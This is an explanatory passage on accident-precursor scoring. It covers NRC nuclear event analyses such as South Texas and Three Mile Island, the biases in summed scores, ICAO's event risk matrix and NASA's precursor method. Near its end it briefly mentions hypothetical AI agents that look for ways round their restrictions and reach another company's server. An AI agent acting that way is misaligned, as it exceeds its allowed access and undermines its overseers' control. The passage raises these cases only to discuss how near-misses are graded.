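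Probability theory doesn't require the analyst to draw the line there. The same invented reactor gets very different scores depending on which facts the analyst treats as given. For the last two rows of the table below, the plant loses grid power once in 32 years, and the second generator is unavailable on 3.5% of demands, about 2% because it fails and 1.5% because it is under repair.

| Facts held fixed | Chance of core damage |
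|---|---|
| Power loss, repair, and the first generator's success | 0 |
| Power loss and repair (the NRC's rule) | 1 in 500 |
| Power loss only | about 1 in 14,000 |
| None of them | about 1 in 460,000 a year |

One objection to the NRC's rule is that it treats good and bad luck differently. A generator that fails once in 50 demands is scored as certain to fail if it happens to fail today, but if it happens to work, it is still scored as having a 1-in-50 chance of failing. The score is therefore higher than a neutral observer might have given before anyone knew whether the generators would start.

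The arithmetic in that objection is correct, but the number is meant to describe the protection left after the failures. Today's success still counts in the generator's reliability record. Because the NRC applies the same rule to every event, its ranking of events can be useful even to someone who would have chosen a different rule. Scores that follow different rules can't be compared, and the second and third rows of the table differ by a factor of 28.

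### South Texas, July 2024

The NRC's inspection report *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) shows step by step how the agency scored an incident at a Texas plant. On the morning of 24 July 2024, a shunt reactor caught fire in the plant's switchyard. This is an oil-filled device that controls voltage on power lines and is unrelated to the nuclear reactor. Hot, ionised smoke shorted one of Unit 1's two grid connections, then the other. Unit 1 lost grid power and shut down. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 24, 2024* (2024) records that the plant declared an "unusual event" 16 minutes after the fire began, because it had been without grid power for more than 15 minutes.

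The switchyard's operator had moved the device close to both connections in 2014, so the plant could lose both from a single cause. The company that runs the plant had not sought the NRC's approval, and the NRC cited it for a violation in April 2026. An NRC analyst scored the event to decide how serious the violation was.

The analyst first had the model corrected to include backup equipment that the plant keeps for long power losses, and an emergency transformer that could feed a safety circuit. The correction also removed a form of room cooling that the plant would not have had without grid power. The analyst then set the probability of losing grid power to 1 and that of every other initiating event to 0, and gave the crew a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing to restore grid power. The resulting probability was about 2.5 in a million. Of that, 85% came from paths in which the crew restores grid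 power, but the pumps that feed water to the steam generators all fail. "Feed and bleed", the fallback in which operators pump water into the reactor's cooling circuit and let it out through a relief valve, also fails in these paths.

All three of Unit 1's diesel generators and all four of those pumps started that day, according to Hunter (2025), *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function*. Most of the score therefore comes from hypothetical failures of safeguards that worked.

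Feed and bleed, the fallback, needs one of two relief valves. Since November 2021 a loose electrical connection had kept operators from opening one of them, but nobody in the control room knew. A test found the fault in October 2024, more than ten weeks after the fire. The precursor programme counted the valve as failed in its own analysis of the power loss and calculated 3.6 in a million, which the annual report rounds to 4. With a working valve, the figure would have been 3.0.

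The 2026 evaluation also shows how much such a score depends on its inputs. The company disagreed with some of the failure data, so the analyst tried the company's values one at a time.

| Change to the model | CCDP, in a million |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Leave out one shared failure of the feedwater pumps | 2.4 |
| Company's failure rate for water tanks | 2.3 |
| Company's estimate of operators failing to start feed and bleed | 2.2 |
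| Company's failure rate for the steam-driven feedwater pump | 1.8 |
| Company's data on its own diesel generators | 0.99 |

Four of the five changes barely affect the score. The last one cuts it by more than half, to just below one in a million, the level at which the NRC starts to treat an event as significant. The choice between industry-wide and local data on diesel generators therefore affected the score more than whether the relief valve worked. When the analyst drew the model's inputs at random from their uncertainty ranges 5,000 times, about 70% of the results were above one in a million, with a median of 2.3 in a million and a mean of 3.2 in a million.

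The analyst expressed high confidence in the result because it agreed with the earlier precursor analysis, but both analyses used the NRC's model of the plant and would share its errors. The company, using a separate model, also put the event in the lowest band above the threshold and found similar sequences, but it gave no figure.

### Scoring a degraded condition

A degraded condition has no initiating event to set to 1. The analyst instead estimates how much the plant's core damage frequency rose while the safeguard was out and multiplies the rise by how long the fault lasted:

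**ΔCDP = (core damage frequency with the fault − ordinary frequency) × exposure time**

Suppose that a plant's ordinary frequency is 1×10⁻⁵ a year, or one core damage accident in 100,000 years, and that losing a diesel generator raises it to 5×10⁻⁵. If the generator is broken for 94 days, the increase is

**4×10⁻⁵ × 94/365 ≈ 1×10⁻⁵**

or about one in 100,000. The frequencies are invented, but 94 days is the exposure time that Hunter lists for the Waterford generator that failed its test in October 2024.

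The exposure period starts when the equipment can no longer do its job, which may be long before anyone notices. If a generator fails its monthly test because of a fault that arose just after the last successful one, the exposure is a month, even if staff repair it the same afternoon. The NRC's handbook caps the exposure at one year. The relief valve at South Texas could not be opened by hand for about three years, so its score covers only about a third of that time.

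The ΔCDP depends on how much a fault raises the risk of core damage and for how long, so a minor fault that lasts all year can score higher than a serious one that lasts an hour. At Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee in May 2024, an operator closed the wrong valve while one of a cooling system's two trains was down for maintenance, which left both out of action. Another operator action reopened the valve four minutes later. NRC inspectors put the lapse in the lowest category.

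If a reactor trips while some equipment is already degraded, the NRC does both calculations and reports the higher result rather than the sum, because the sum would count some of the same risk twice.

### When outages overlap

Two faults at the same time can be far more dangerous than the same two faults in different months. The NRC calls overlapping outages "windowed events", and its analysts search up to a year of the plant's event reports for them.

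In one of the NRC's examples, a diesel generator could not have worked at any point in a 15-day period, and for seven of those days the second generator was also down for major maintenance. The analyst scores the eight days with one generator missing separately from the seven with both missing, then adds the results. To illustrate the effect with invented frequencies, the plant above could be at 1×10⁻⁵ a year normally, 5×10⁻⁵ with one generator out, and 1×10⁻³ with both out.

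| Period | Rise in frequency, per year | Days | ΔCDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generator out | 4×10⁻⁵ | 8 | 0.9 in a million |
| Both out | 99×10⁻⁵ | 7 | 19 in a million |
| Total | | 15 | 20 in a million |

Scoring the two outages separately would give about 2.4 in a million, which is eight times too low because almost all the risk came from the seven days when they overlapped.

The NRC's models already allow for planned maintenance. They assume a diesel generator is down for testing or repair 1.48% of the time, or about five hours in 15 days. (The NRC's worked example gives 2.5 hours because it multiplies by seven days instead of 15.) The actual downtime was seven days, far more than expected, so the analyst has to enter it explicitly and remove the ordinary 1.48% from the other eight days to avoid counting the maintenance twice. If the second generator had been down for only 15 hours in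 a three-month outage, when the model would expect about 32, the ordinary allowance would have been enough.

That shortcut applies only when no initiating event has occurred. When one has, the analyst always marks equipment that was under maintenance as unavailable, as at Catawba.

The South Texas relief valve shows how a short overlap between outages can add a disproportionate share of the risk. Hunter scored the valve's exposure, capped at one year, in two parts. For 8,724 hours, only that valve could not be opened by hand. For the other 36 hours, its twin was also out for tests and maintenance. Those 36 hours were 0.4% of the year but accounted for about 13% of the added risk, which totaled 0.56 in a million, below the threshold.

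The NRC's model of South Texas leaves out fires inside the plant, so Hunter estimated their effect from the company's own fire study. That study put the chance of core damage from fires at 0.63 in a million a year, or 1.78 times that if the valve were certain to fail. The difference, 0.49 in a million, brought the total to 1.1. Hunter then found four other outages during the year that added noticeably to the total. Three involved the plant's cooling water systems and one involved an injection pump. Together they added 1.4 in a million with the valve broken, bringing the total to about 2.5, which was published as 3.

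Most of that last addition has little to do with the valve. The same four outages would have scored about 1.3 in a million with a working valve, so the overlap added only about 0.1 in a million. None of the four had counted as a precursor on its own, but together they account for more than half the score that the NRC published for the valve. A score can depend as much on how analysts group faults into events as on what they hold fixed within each event.

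### Thresholds

An event is a *precursor* if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), with one exception for initiating events.

| Score | NRC's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ or more | Precursor | South Texas 1, July 2024: 4×10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ or more | Important precursor | Duane Arnold, August 2020: 8×10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻³ or more | Significant precursor | Catawba 2, February 1996: 2×10⁻³ |

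The NRC reports significant precursors to Congress. A windstorm cut grid power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. In *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, Hunter (2021) scored the event just below the threshold for a significant precursor.

The exception covers plants where a fairly ordinary event already has a CCDP above one in a million. For each plant, the NRC calculates the CCDP of permanently losing the main feedwater supply, and of permanently losing the condenser that normally removes the reactor's heat. If either figure is above one in a million, the higher one becomes that plant's threshold for initiating events. Since 1988, this rule has kept routine shutdowns, in which no safety equipment fails, off the list.

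A transformer fire at Waterford on 21 March 2024 took the fire brigade 41 minutes to put out. The reactor tripped, one of its safety circuits lost grid power and had to run on a diesel generator, and a control fault sent too much water to the steam generators. The reactor cooled fast enough to trigger an emergency injection signal, although pressure recovered before any water went in. Hunter gives the event a CCDP of 6 in a million, which is higher than the 4 in a million for South Texas 1 in July. But Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor, while the South Texas 1 event was. Hunter doesn't give the threshold for South Texas 1, but it must have been lower than the event's score.

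A plant that copes badly with the loss of its feedwater therefore gets a higher threshold, so the same score can make an event a precursor at one site but not at another. This makes sense for picking out events that were unusual for the plant. For comparing how close two events came to core damage, the score is a better guide than whether the NRC counts the event as a precursor. Judging by their scores, Waterford's fire came closer than the power loss at South Texas, but both scores are very uncertain.

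Catawba 2's score was more than 500 times that of South Texas 1, although both plants lost grid power while operating at full power. Catawba had one generator running, while South Texas had three. The models have also changed since 1996, which may explain part of the gap.

### Scoring a lapse instead of an event

The NRC also uses the same plant models in its *Significance Determination Process*, which scores performance deficiencies, meaning things that a company should have done and didn't. It assigns each deficiency a colour by how much risk it added: Green below one in a million, White up to one in 100,000, Yellow up to one in 10,000, and Red above that.

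The precursor programme counts everything that was wrong at the time, even equipment that was down for routine maintenance and faults that were nobody's lapse. The Significance Determination Process generally covers one deficiency at a time and leaves out other outages with separate causes. It also doesn't usually set the probability of an initiating event to 1, even if the event happened. The NRC's inspectors are judging the company's conduct, and neglecting a pump is the same lapse whether or not the grid fails that week.

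For a degraded condition caused by a single lapse, the two programmes usually make the same assumptions, and the precursor programme adopts the other's result. It did so for eight of the ten precursors of 2024. The official score for those eight is a colour, which gives the risk only to within a factor of ten.

The NRC's 2026 evaluation of South Texas was an exception to the usual practice. Its analyst scored a lapse, the unapproved move of the shunt reactor, but set the probability of the resulting loss of power to 1. The analyst then subtracted the risk the plant would have carried anyway from switchyard failures of this kind, which occur about nine times in 1,000 years in the model, but this hardly changed the figure. At 2.5 in a million, the violation was White, the third most severe of the NRC's levels. The company accepted the finding, and the NRC proposed no fine because the company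 had found the underlying cause and corrected it promptly.

Scoring the move by the risk it added each year would have given a different colour. There was one such fire in the ten years after the move, which suggests a rate of very roughly 0.1 a year. Multiplying that rate by a CCDP of 2.5 in a million gives an added risk of about 0.25 in a million over a year, which is Green. To reach White on this basis, the move would have had to cause a loss of power every two and a half years. Both calculations use the same fire, plant and model, but the results differ tenfold because only the second multiplies by the yearly chance of a fire, while the first takes the fire as certain.

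## Whether precursor scores matched the accident record

If precursor scores are accurate probabilities, a thousand events that each score one in a thousand should include about one core damage accident. The scores begin in 1969, and the United States has had one such accident since then, the partial meltdown of the second reactor at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979. One accident is a weak test, but accidents are the best outside check on the scores, which come from models.

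### The scores since 1969

The NRC's 2024 programme summary lists 57 significant precursors, the events that scored at least one in a thousand. The list leaves out the Three Mile Island accident, which did damage the core.

Two events scored far higher than the rest, none of which scored above 0.03. The first, at Browns Ferry in Alabama in March 1975, scored 0.4. An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire that burned through control cables. Unit 1 lost all of its emergency core cooling, and the operators cooled it with relief valves and pumps meant for other jobs. The second, at Rancho Seco in California in March 1978, scored 0.3. A power supply for instruments failed, which cut off the main feedwater and tripped the reactor. The instruments wrongly showed plenty of water in the steam generators, so the operators were slow to open the emergency feedwater valves and a steam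 generator boiled dry.

The most recent event on the list is from 2002, when inspectors and staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found several faults on different dates. Leaks from cracked nozzles had damaged the steel head of the reactor vessel, and debris could have blocked the emergency cooling water. Together the faults scored 6 in 1,000, although no initiating event had occurred.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of their scores |
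|---|---|---|
| 1969–79 | 41 | 1.00 |
| 1980–89 | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990–99 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000–23 | 1 | 0.006 |

The NRC rounds most scores to one digit, so the sums are approximate.

### Three Mile Island and its forerunners

At Three Mile Island the reactor lost its main feedwater, and closed valves kept the emergency supply from reaching the steam generators. A relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that controls pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, opened and stuck open. Emergency pumps started replacing the water that escaped, but the operators turned them down because a gauge led them to think the circuit was too full. They took more than two hours to close the backup valve that stopped the leak.

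The same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977, six weeks after the reactor first started up. A false signal cut the feedwater to one steam generator, and the relief valve lifted nine times and then stayed open. The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island reported that the Davis-Besse operators also interfered with the emergency injection, apparently misled by the same reading. But their reactor was at only 9% power, and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes.

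The Davis-Besse event scored 1 in 1,000, the minimum for inclusion on the list. Of the 36 listed events from before the accident, 29 scored higher. One of those, at Three Mile Island 2 on 23 April 1978, scored 6 in 1,000. The reactor tripped from 30% power and steam relief valves stayed open for about four minutes, which cooled the reactor so fast that the pressurizer level was lost for a minute. Despite its higher score, this event had less in common with the accident than the Davis-Besse event did, because the valves released steam from the steam generators' side of the plant.

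Nobody could have used these scores as a warning, because the programme's first report, Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, appeared in 1982 and covered the events of 1969–79. We can still ask whether one in a thousand was a reasonable score for the Davis-Besse event.

The list has three later events in which a pressurizer relief valve opened and failed to close properly: Crystal River in 1980 (5 in 1,000), Davis-Besse again in 1985 (1 in 100) and Turkey Point 3 in 1986 (1 in 1,000). If the Three Mile Island accident had the same one-in-a-thousand chance of core damage as its forerunner, the five scores add up to 0.018, or about a 1 in 55 chance that at least one of the events would end in core damage. This comparison is somewhat biased against the scores, since anyone who groups events after an accident will tend to pick the group that the accident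 belongs to. But it suggests that one in a thousand was too low.

One reason may be that the early scores described an average plant. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984), in the sequel to the first report, warned that their probabilities came from the whole fleet and did not give the chance of core damage at the particular reactor where an event happened. Babcock & Wilcox made the reactors at Three Mile Island 2, Davis-Besse, Rancho Seco and Crystal River. If those reactors shared a weakness, a fleet average would understate the risk at those plants.

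A more important reason is that the operators at both plants cut back a safeguard that was working. Pump failure rates don't measure how often operators turn pumps down because they misread the situation. The main evidence from Davis-Besse was that a trained crew had done this, and someone reading an account of the event could have seen the danger without any score. A score depends on the model's estimate of the remaining protection, so it can be far too low when the event exposes an accident path that the model handles badly.

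### Adding up the scores

One pair of similar events is a poor test of 57 scores, so it is better to test them together. Suppose that N dangerous conditions could arise somewhere in the fleet over T reactor-years. Condition i arises with probability cᵢ, and if it does, core damage follows with probability pᵢ. The expected number of core damage accidents is

**c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + c_N p_N**

Nobody knows all the c's, but the operating record can stand in for them. Condition i turns up in the record with probability cᵢ and then adds its score, pᵢ, to the total, so on average it contributes cᵢpᵢ. The scores of the events that did happen therefore add up, on average, to the expected number of accidents:

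**core damage frequency ≈ sum of the scores ÷ reactor-years**

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) derive the formula this way in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. It is equivalent to the earlier product of two factors. If a fleet loses grid power 20 times in 500 reactor-years, and each loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in core damage, the scores add up to 0.02. Dividing by 500 gives a frequency of 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Multiplying the rate of power losses by the failure probability gives the same result.

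The derivation requires every path to core damage to start from exactly one of the conditions, or the sum will count that path twice. It also requires each score to be the probability of core damage given its own condition and nothing else that happened that day.

The scores of the 36 significant precursors before the Three Mile Island accident add up to 0.96 and those of the 21 after it to 0.11, for a total of 1.06. One accident happened, which is close to that total but is weak evidence that the scores were accurate. If accidents occur at random, seeing one is consistent (at the usual 95% level) with a true expected number from 0.025 to 5.6. The scores could be 40 times too high or five times too low without contradicting the record.

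Browns Ferry (0.4) and Rancho Seco (0.3) make up 0.7 of the total. If those scores were right, there was a 42% chance (0.6 × 0.7) that neither event would end in core damage, so their safe outcomes are weak evidence about whether the scores were sensible. The later scores imply a 90% chance of no accident among those 21 events, so the absence of one barely tests them either.

The check is also not fully independent of the scores. Cottrell and colleagues took many of their models' failure probabilities from the same operating record and counted the closed emergency feedwater valves at Three Mile Island as one of the failures.

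### The first estimate and the objections to it

Minarick and Kukielka selected 169 precursors from about 19,400 event reports. According to an NRC account, they estimated a core damage frequency of 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years. The three largest contributions to the estimate came from Browns Ferry, Rancho Seco and the Three Mile Island accident. Two drafts had already gone out for comment, but another NRC document describes the published report as controversial because its estimate was comparatively high.

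According to Cottrell and colleagues, the industry mainly complained that the analysts had used standard event trees for all plants and overlooked features at individual plants that would have made some events less serious. Other reviewers objected that the report gave no uncertainty estimate, mixed actual statistics with conditional probabilities, and seemed to lack clear objectives.

The 1984 report met some of these objections. A draft went to every affected power company, and more than 80% responded, which led to changes in the list of events and better information about particular plants. The report adjusted the event trees for some differences in design, such as whether a plant had a certain kind of relief valve. It also added uncertainty ranges, tested how the results changed with different inputs, and stated the programme's purpose.

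They kept the standard trees, though, and 47% of their estimate for pressurised-water reactors came from sequences that did not easily fit them. The analyses of 1984 and 1985 were the first to sort plants into classes by design, and Sattison dates the first use of models for individual plants to the events of 1994. There were then 75 models for more than 100 reactors. It therefore took over a decade to fully address the industry's main objection.

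Reviewers also disagreed about how much credit to give operators for fixing a failure in time. Cottrell and colleagues sorted failures into four classes and counted each as a fraction of a full failure.

| Analysts' judgement of the failure | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Not recoverable in time | 0.58 |
| Recoverable at the equipment | 0.34 |
| Recoverable from the control room, but not routinely | 0.12 |
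| Recoverable from the control room as a routine matter | 0.04 |

The closed valves at Three Mile Island went into the third class, so a failure that helped to cause a meltdown counted as about an eighth of a failure. The authors found eight failures of emergency feedwater in pressurised-water reactors, which together counted as 2.14 failures. They divided this by an estimated 7,862 demands and got a failure probability of 2.7 in 10,000. The choice of class rested on engineering judgement, and moving a failure from the first class to the last would cut its contribution by a factor of 14.

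The revised estimate for 1969–79 was 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, and the estimate for 1980–81 was 1.6 in 10,000, a fourteenfold drop. The analysts said that, given the uncertainty, the drop should count only as a sign of a downward trend. Part of it came from a change in their assumptions. Before the accident, operators had no procedures for feed and bleed, the fallback for a total loss of feedwater, so the analysts assumed that it was unavailable. For the period after the accident, the analysts gave it some chance of working, depending on the plant. The new procedures did reduce the risk, but the analysts again had to judge by how much.

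### Counting the same failure twice

The complaint about mixing statistics with conditional probabilities was more fundamental than the others. The NRC treats failures that occurred as certain but still counts the chance that working safeguards would have failed. This can be reasonable for one event, but it inflates the total when scores are added across many events.

Suppose a fleet of plants loses grid power 100 times, each plant has a single safeguard, and that safeguard fails twice, causing two accidents. An analyst would estimate from this record that the safeguard's failure probability is 2 in 100. The two events with a failure score 1 each and the other 98 score 0.02 each, so the total is 3.96, almost twice the number of accidents. The total is too high because it counts each failure when it happens and again as a possibility in the events where the safeguard worked.

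Either of two consistent rules would remove the error. The analyst could score all 100 events 0.02, or could score only what happened, giving two events a 1 and the other 98 a zero. Both sets of scores add up to 2. But the first rule would rank an event with a failed safeguard no higher than one without, and the second would score every near-miss zero. The NRC's inconsistent rule avoids both problems, which makes it useful for ranking events.

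The error multiplies when there are several safeguards. If two safeguards fail independently and the analyst estimates both failure probabilities from the same events, the sum is almost four times too high. With three safeguards, it is almost eight times too high.

The error shrinks if a safeguard fails more often in real emergencies than in tests. Suppose the safeguard in the example also passed 10,000 tests. Pooling the tests with the emergencies gives a failure probability of about 2 in 10,000, so the 98 successful events now add only about 0.02, and the total is very close to 2. Cottrell and colleagues concluded that the overcount for each safeguard is a factor of between one and two, depending on how strongly the initiating event and the failure are linked.

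They also described errors in the other direction. Plants did not have to report every loss of feedwater, so the authors estimated the contribution of unreported losses separately. Hazards that had never produced an event, such as a large pipe break, added nothing to the sum. The failure probabilities also left out some links between safeguards. The authors acknowledged that the estimate was biased and said work on an unbiased method was under way.

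Researchers including Cooke and Goossens, Bier, and Johnson and Rasmuson later worked on the problem, but it was still unresolved in 2018, when Wheatley and colleagues called for a stricter definition of a precursor to avoid double counting. They also criticised scoring the Three Mile Island accident as 1, because the relief valve could have closed, so the same circumstances would not have led to core damage every time. That score alone adds 2.3 in 10,000 to their estimate for all US reactor-years, nearly as much as the 2.5 in 10,000 from all the other US precursors together.

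The bias matters most for estimating the absolute level of risk. It matters less for comparing two periods if the method stays the same, and it does not affect the ranking of events.

### A few events carry the total

Even an unbiased sum would be unstable, because a few events make up most of it. The 58 precursors that Cottrell and colleagues scored for 1980–81 add up to about 0.026, and six of them account for four-fifths of that. Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for two-thirds of the total for the 57 significant precursors. If the engineer at Browns Ferry had not started a fire with a candle, the sum for 1969–79 would be 0.6 instead of 1.0.

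The pattern continues at a much lower level of risk. Hunter counted 74 precursors in 2015–2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of grid power, made up about 65% of the summed risk, and one of these was the windstorm at Duane Arnold.

Hunter found no statistically significant trend in the summed risk over the decade (p = 0.7). If the underlying risk were constant, a trend at least as strong as the one in the data would appear by chance about 70% of the time. The lack of significant increases is weak evidence for his view that the industry and its regulator were managing risk effectively, because a gradual decline in maintenance would change the total far less than one more windstorm like Duane Arnold's, and so would be hard to detect.

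Event counts are steadier, but most of the events contribute little risk. Counts can also obscure a recent change. Failures of emergency diesel generators produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, tying the programme's highest three-year total, set in 1990–92. Yet a test over the full ten years found no significant trend (p = 0.2).

### What else changed the counts

The NRC reports a statistically significant fall in the rate of precursors between 1969 and 2023. It concludes that safety appears to have improved significantly, but cautions that precursor data should be only one input to that judgement. Sattison, who reviewed the programme's results up to 1997, wrote that its reports should not be used to determine overall risk trends because the selection rules and models had changed so much.

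The figures for 1982 and 1983 illustrate his concern. The NRC initially skipped those years and analysed them only between 1994 and 1997, using later rules. Forester's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, a later volume in the series, lists 109 events from those two years that scored at least one in a million, or about 55 a year. The same threshold gives 21 a year for 1980–81 and 33 for 1984, which the NRC analysed in the 1980s. Reactors are unlikely to have become more than twice as dangerous for two years and then recovered, so much of the difference probably comes from the method.

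| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| From 1984, plants had to report every reactor trip in detail | More events for analysts to find |
| From 1987, events below one in a million no longer counted | Lower counts (33 instead of 63 in 1987) |
| Until 1992, analysts used simplified calculations | Some early scores too high |
| From the late 1990s, screening caught long outages of single components | Higher counts |
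| Models added earthquakes (used from 2018) and high winds (from 2020) | Higher scores for degraded conditions |

The NRC also set aside many events as impractical to analyse. For 1990 it set aside 53 events and identified 28 precursors, while for 1995 it set aside one and identified ten. A low precursor count from around 1990 is therefore less informative than a low count from later years.

Most of these changes make the decline in precursors look smaller than it was. The early screening usually left out failures of one set of equipment when a backup was available, and the NRC now thinks its counts for the 1970s and 1980s are too low. The main exception is the simplified calculations, which may have exaggerated how close some early events came to core damage. The number of precursors has almost certainly fallen, but how much the risk has fallen is less certain.

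### The same sum in other countries

Wheatley and colleagues applied the summed estimator to four groups of countries, so it can be checked against more accidents. Because they had no precursor scores outside the United States, they converted ratings on the International Nuclear Event Scale, which grades the severity of events, into rough probabilities. The third column below shows their frequencies multiplied by their reactor-years. It leaves out the accidents themselves and all the events at Fukushima in March 2011.

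| Region | Reactor-years | Accidents expected from precursors | Reactors with core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,300 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Northern and western Europe, Canada | 5,500 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Japan, South Korea, India | 2,800 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 2,300 | 1.1 | 1 |

The precursors imply about three accidents in total, and five reactors suffered core damage. That is reasonable agreement for such a crude conversion. The US row largely repeats the earlier comparison with Three Mile Island.

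The third row shows where the method is weakest. A single earthquake and tsunami damaged three cores at Fukushima Daiichi, in a region whose other precursors implied less than half an accident in 2,800 reactor-years. Summing past events gives no weight to hazards that have not yet appeared in the record, and it treats each reactor's risk as separate even when one wave can flood a whole site. The neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, also flooded but kept one of its four external power lines, and its operators prevented core damage. Each of Daini's four reactors had a precursor score of about 0.1, so those near-misses from a single day add about as much to the sum as all the region's other precursors.

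For the United States, the authors report that the core damage frequency fell a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Their table gives an average of 6 in 100,000 per reactor-year from 1980 onwards, roughly 35 times lower than the figure it implies for earlier years, so the hundredfold drop can only describe the later part of that period. They take the result as support for current risk models, which put the frequency below 1 in 10,000. But US precursor scores also come from risk models, and the authors cite an NRC finding that those models had missed 30% of the more significant precursors between 2000 and 2010.

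## Scoring closeness by judgement, and the errors people make

The NRC's models are based on decades of equipment records, and they still left out some accident paths that real events revealed. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI system and everything around it. A few researchers have built numerical models of particular AI risks, but most people who grade an AI near-miss have to judge for themselves how strong the remaining safeguards were. Airlines and NASA have written procedures for this, and psychologists have studied how people judge near-misses without a procedure.

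### Aviation's two questions

Event Risk Classification comes from the Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) working group, a group of aviation safety specialists who developed it around 2008. According to ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), a guide from the UN's civil aviation agency, the assessor answers two questions about an event that has already happened. If it had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome? And how effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that outcome? The two answers pick out a box in a matrix. These are the ARMS group's default scores, which an airline may change:

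| Most credible accident outcome | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (aircraft lost or several deaths) | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major (one or two deaths, or major damage) | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the ARMS group's manual, the assessor ignores barriers that had already failed and counts the one that stopped the sequence and any behind it. The rating "not effective" is for events in which only luck, or skill beyond what crews train for, prevented an accident. Like the NRC's conditional probability, the score leaves out how likely the event was to happen, according to ICAO's training slides, *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*.

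An incident at San Francisco shows the matrix in use. Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people on board lined up to land on a taxiway that its pilots had mistaken for their runway. Four airliners were waiting there to take off. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2018) found in *Taxiway Overflight, Air Canada Flight 759* that the A320 flew over the first airliner at about 100 feet. The crew then began to climb away, but the aircraft sank to about 60 feet over the second airliner before it rose. The controller told the crew to go around only after they had begun to climb away.

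A collision would have killed many people, so the event belongs in the top row. The crew's earlier navigation checks had failed and the controller had not noticed the error in time, so the assessor ignores both. Only the pilots' eyesight remained. Pilots train to abandon a bad approach, which suggests "minimal" and a score of 500. An assessor who thinks they looked up in time by luck would choose "not effective" and score it 2,500. Someone impressed that the manoeuvre worked might choose "limited", for 102. The highest and lowest scores differ by a factor of about 25, although all three assessors agree on the facts.

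The outcome question also leaves room for choice. ICAO notes that the most credible outcome is subtly different from the worst one, which assessors use in an ordinary risk matrix. Using the most credible outcome keeps a scraped wingtip from being scored as a potential crash, but it also means that the assessor picks the end state, which changes from event to event.

Airlines can add up the scores to see whether their total risk is rising, but this works only if the weights are roughly right. Across the top row the weights rise by a factor of 50, so 50 events with effective barriers count as much as one in which only luck prevented a crash. If the effective barriers would fail once in 10,000 times and the luck would fail half the time, the true ratio is 5,000, and the total gives the milder events a hundred times too much weight relative to the serious ones. An airline with many mild reports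 could see its total fall while its few serious events became more common.

ICAO lists other limits. The assessor needs a model of the barriers before starting, and nobody has reviewed the process since 2010. The group designed it only for aviation, using a linear model of accidents in which one barrier stands behind another. An AI agent that keeps looking for ways round its restrictions does not fit that model well.

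### NASA's search for worse versions

NASA engineers started from the NRC's method and added a step in which they ask what the same fault could have done somewhere else. The *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (NASA, 2011) explains that they did this because the faults that destroyed the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia had already appeared on earlier flights, and the official investigations found that the agency's processes had not revealed how dangerous those faults were.

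Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, describe three working sessions in which engineers tried the method on real shuttle anomalies. For each one, the team identified the physical mechanism behind the anomaly. They then defined a "failure condition of concern", such as a pressure loss above a stated rate, and graded two things:

- how likely the mechanism was to produce that condition;
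- how likely the condition was to have severe consequences.

The two grades combine into one index, and the team also rates the quality of the evidence behind them. The team then repeats the grading for worse versions of the anomaly, in which the same mechanism acts in another place or with greater force. For example, a small leak of hydrazine, a thruster fuel, might not impair the thruster but could damage hardware next to it. A team that doesn't know the mechanism can only guess at this step, and missing information about mechanisms hampered some of the work in all three sessions.

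The second session covered about half of the 125 anomalies recorded on four shuttle flights in 2005 and 2006, and two rules came out of it. The team needed at least two types of evidence to grade something as unlikely. They could cite operating experience to show that something can happen, but never to show that it will not, because arguing from past safe flights tends to make people accept faults as normal.

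The rule on experience discards a little information, since under Bayes' rule every safe flight is some evidence of safety. If a fault has appeared on 100 flights without harm, we can rule out only risks above about 3% per flight, at the usual 95% confidence level. NASA could not accept a 3% chance of losing a crew on each flight, so even that record would not have shown that the risk was acceptable.

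The sessions also exposed a gap in the shuttle's risk model. In the first session, the team graded an anomaly as needing further analysis, then found that the modellers had considered the scenario and dropped it as too improbable. The team recommended reconsidering it. Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues (2010), in *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, treat such discrepancies between model and hardware as the leading sign of an underestimated risk.

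Applying NASA's extra step to the invented AI agent that reached another company's server would mean asking what the same behaviour would have done with wider permissions, or in a product instead of a test. Answering that question can matter more than scoring the event itself, but it requires knowing why the agent looked for a way out.

### Close calls with nuclear war

Researchers who study nuclear war face a severe form of the same difficulty. They have many alarming events but no nuclear exchange to count, and they have only partial information about the safeguards because governments keep the details secret.

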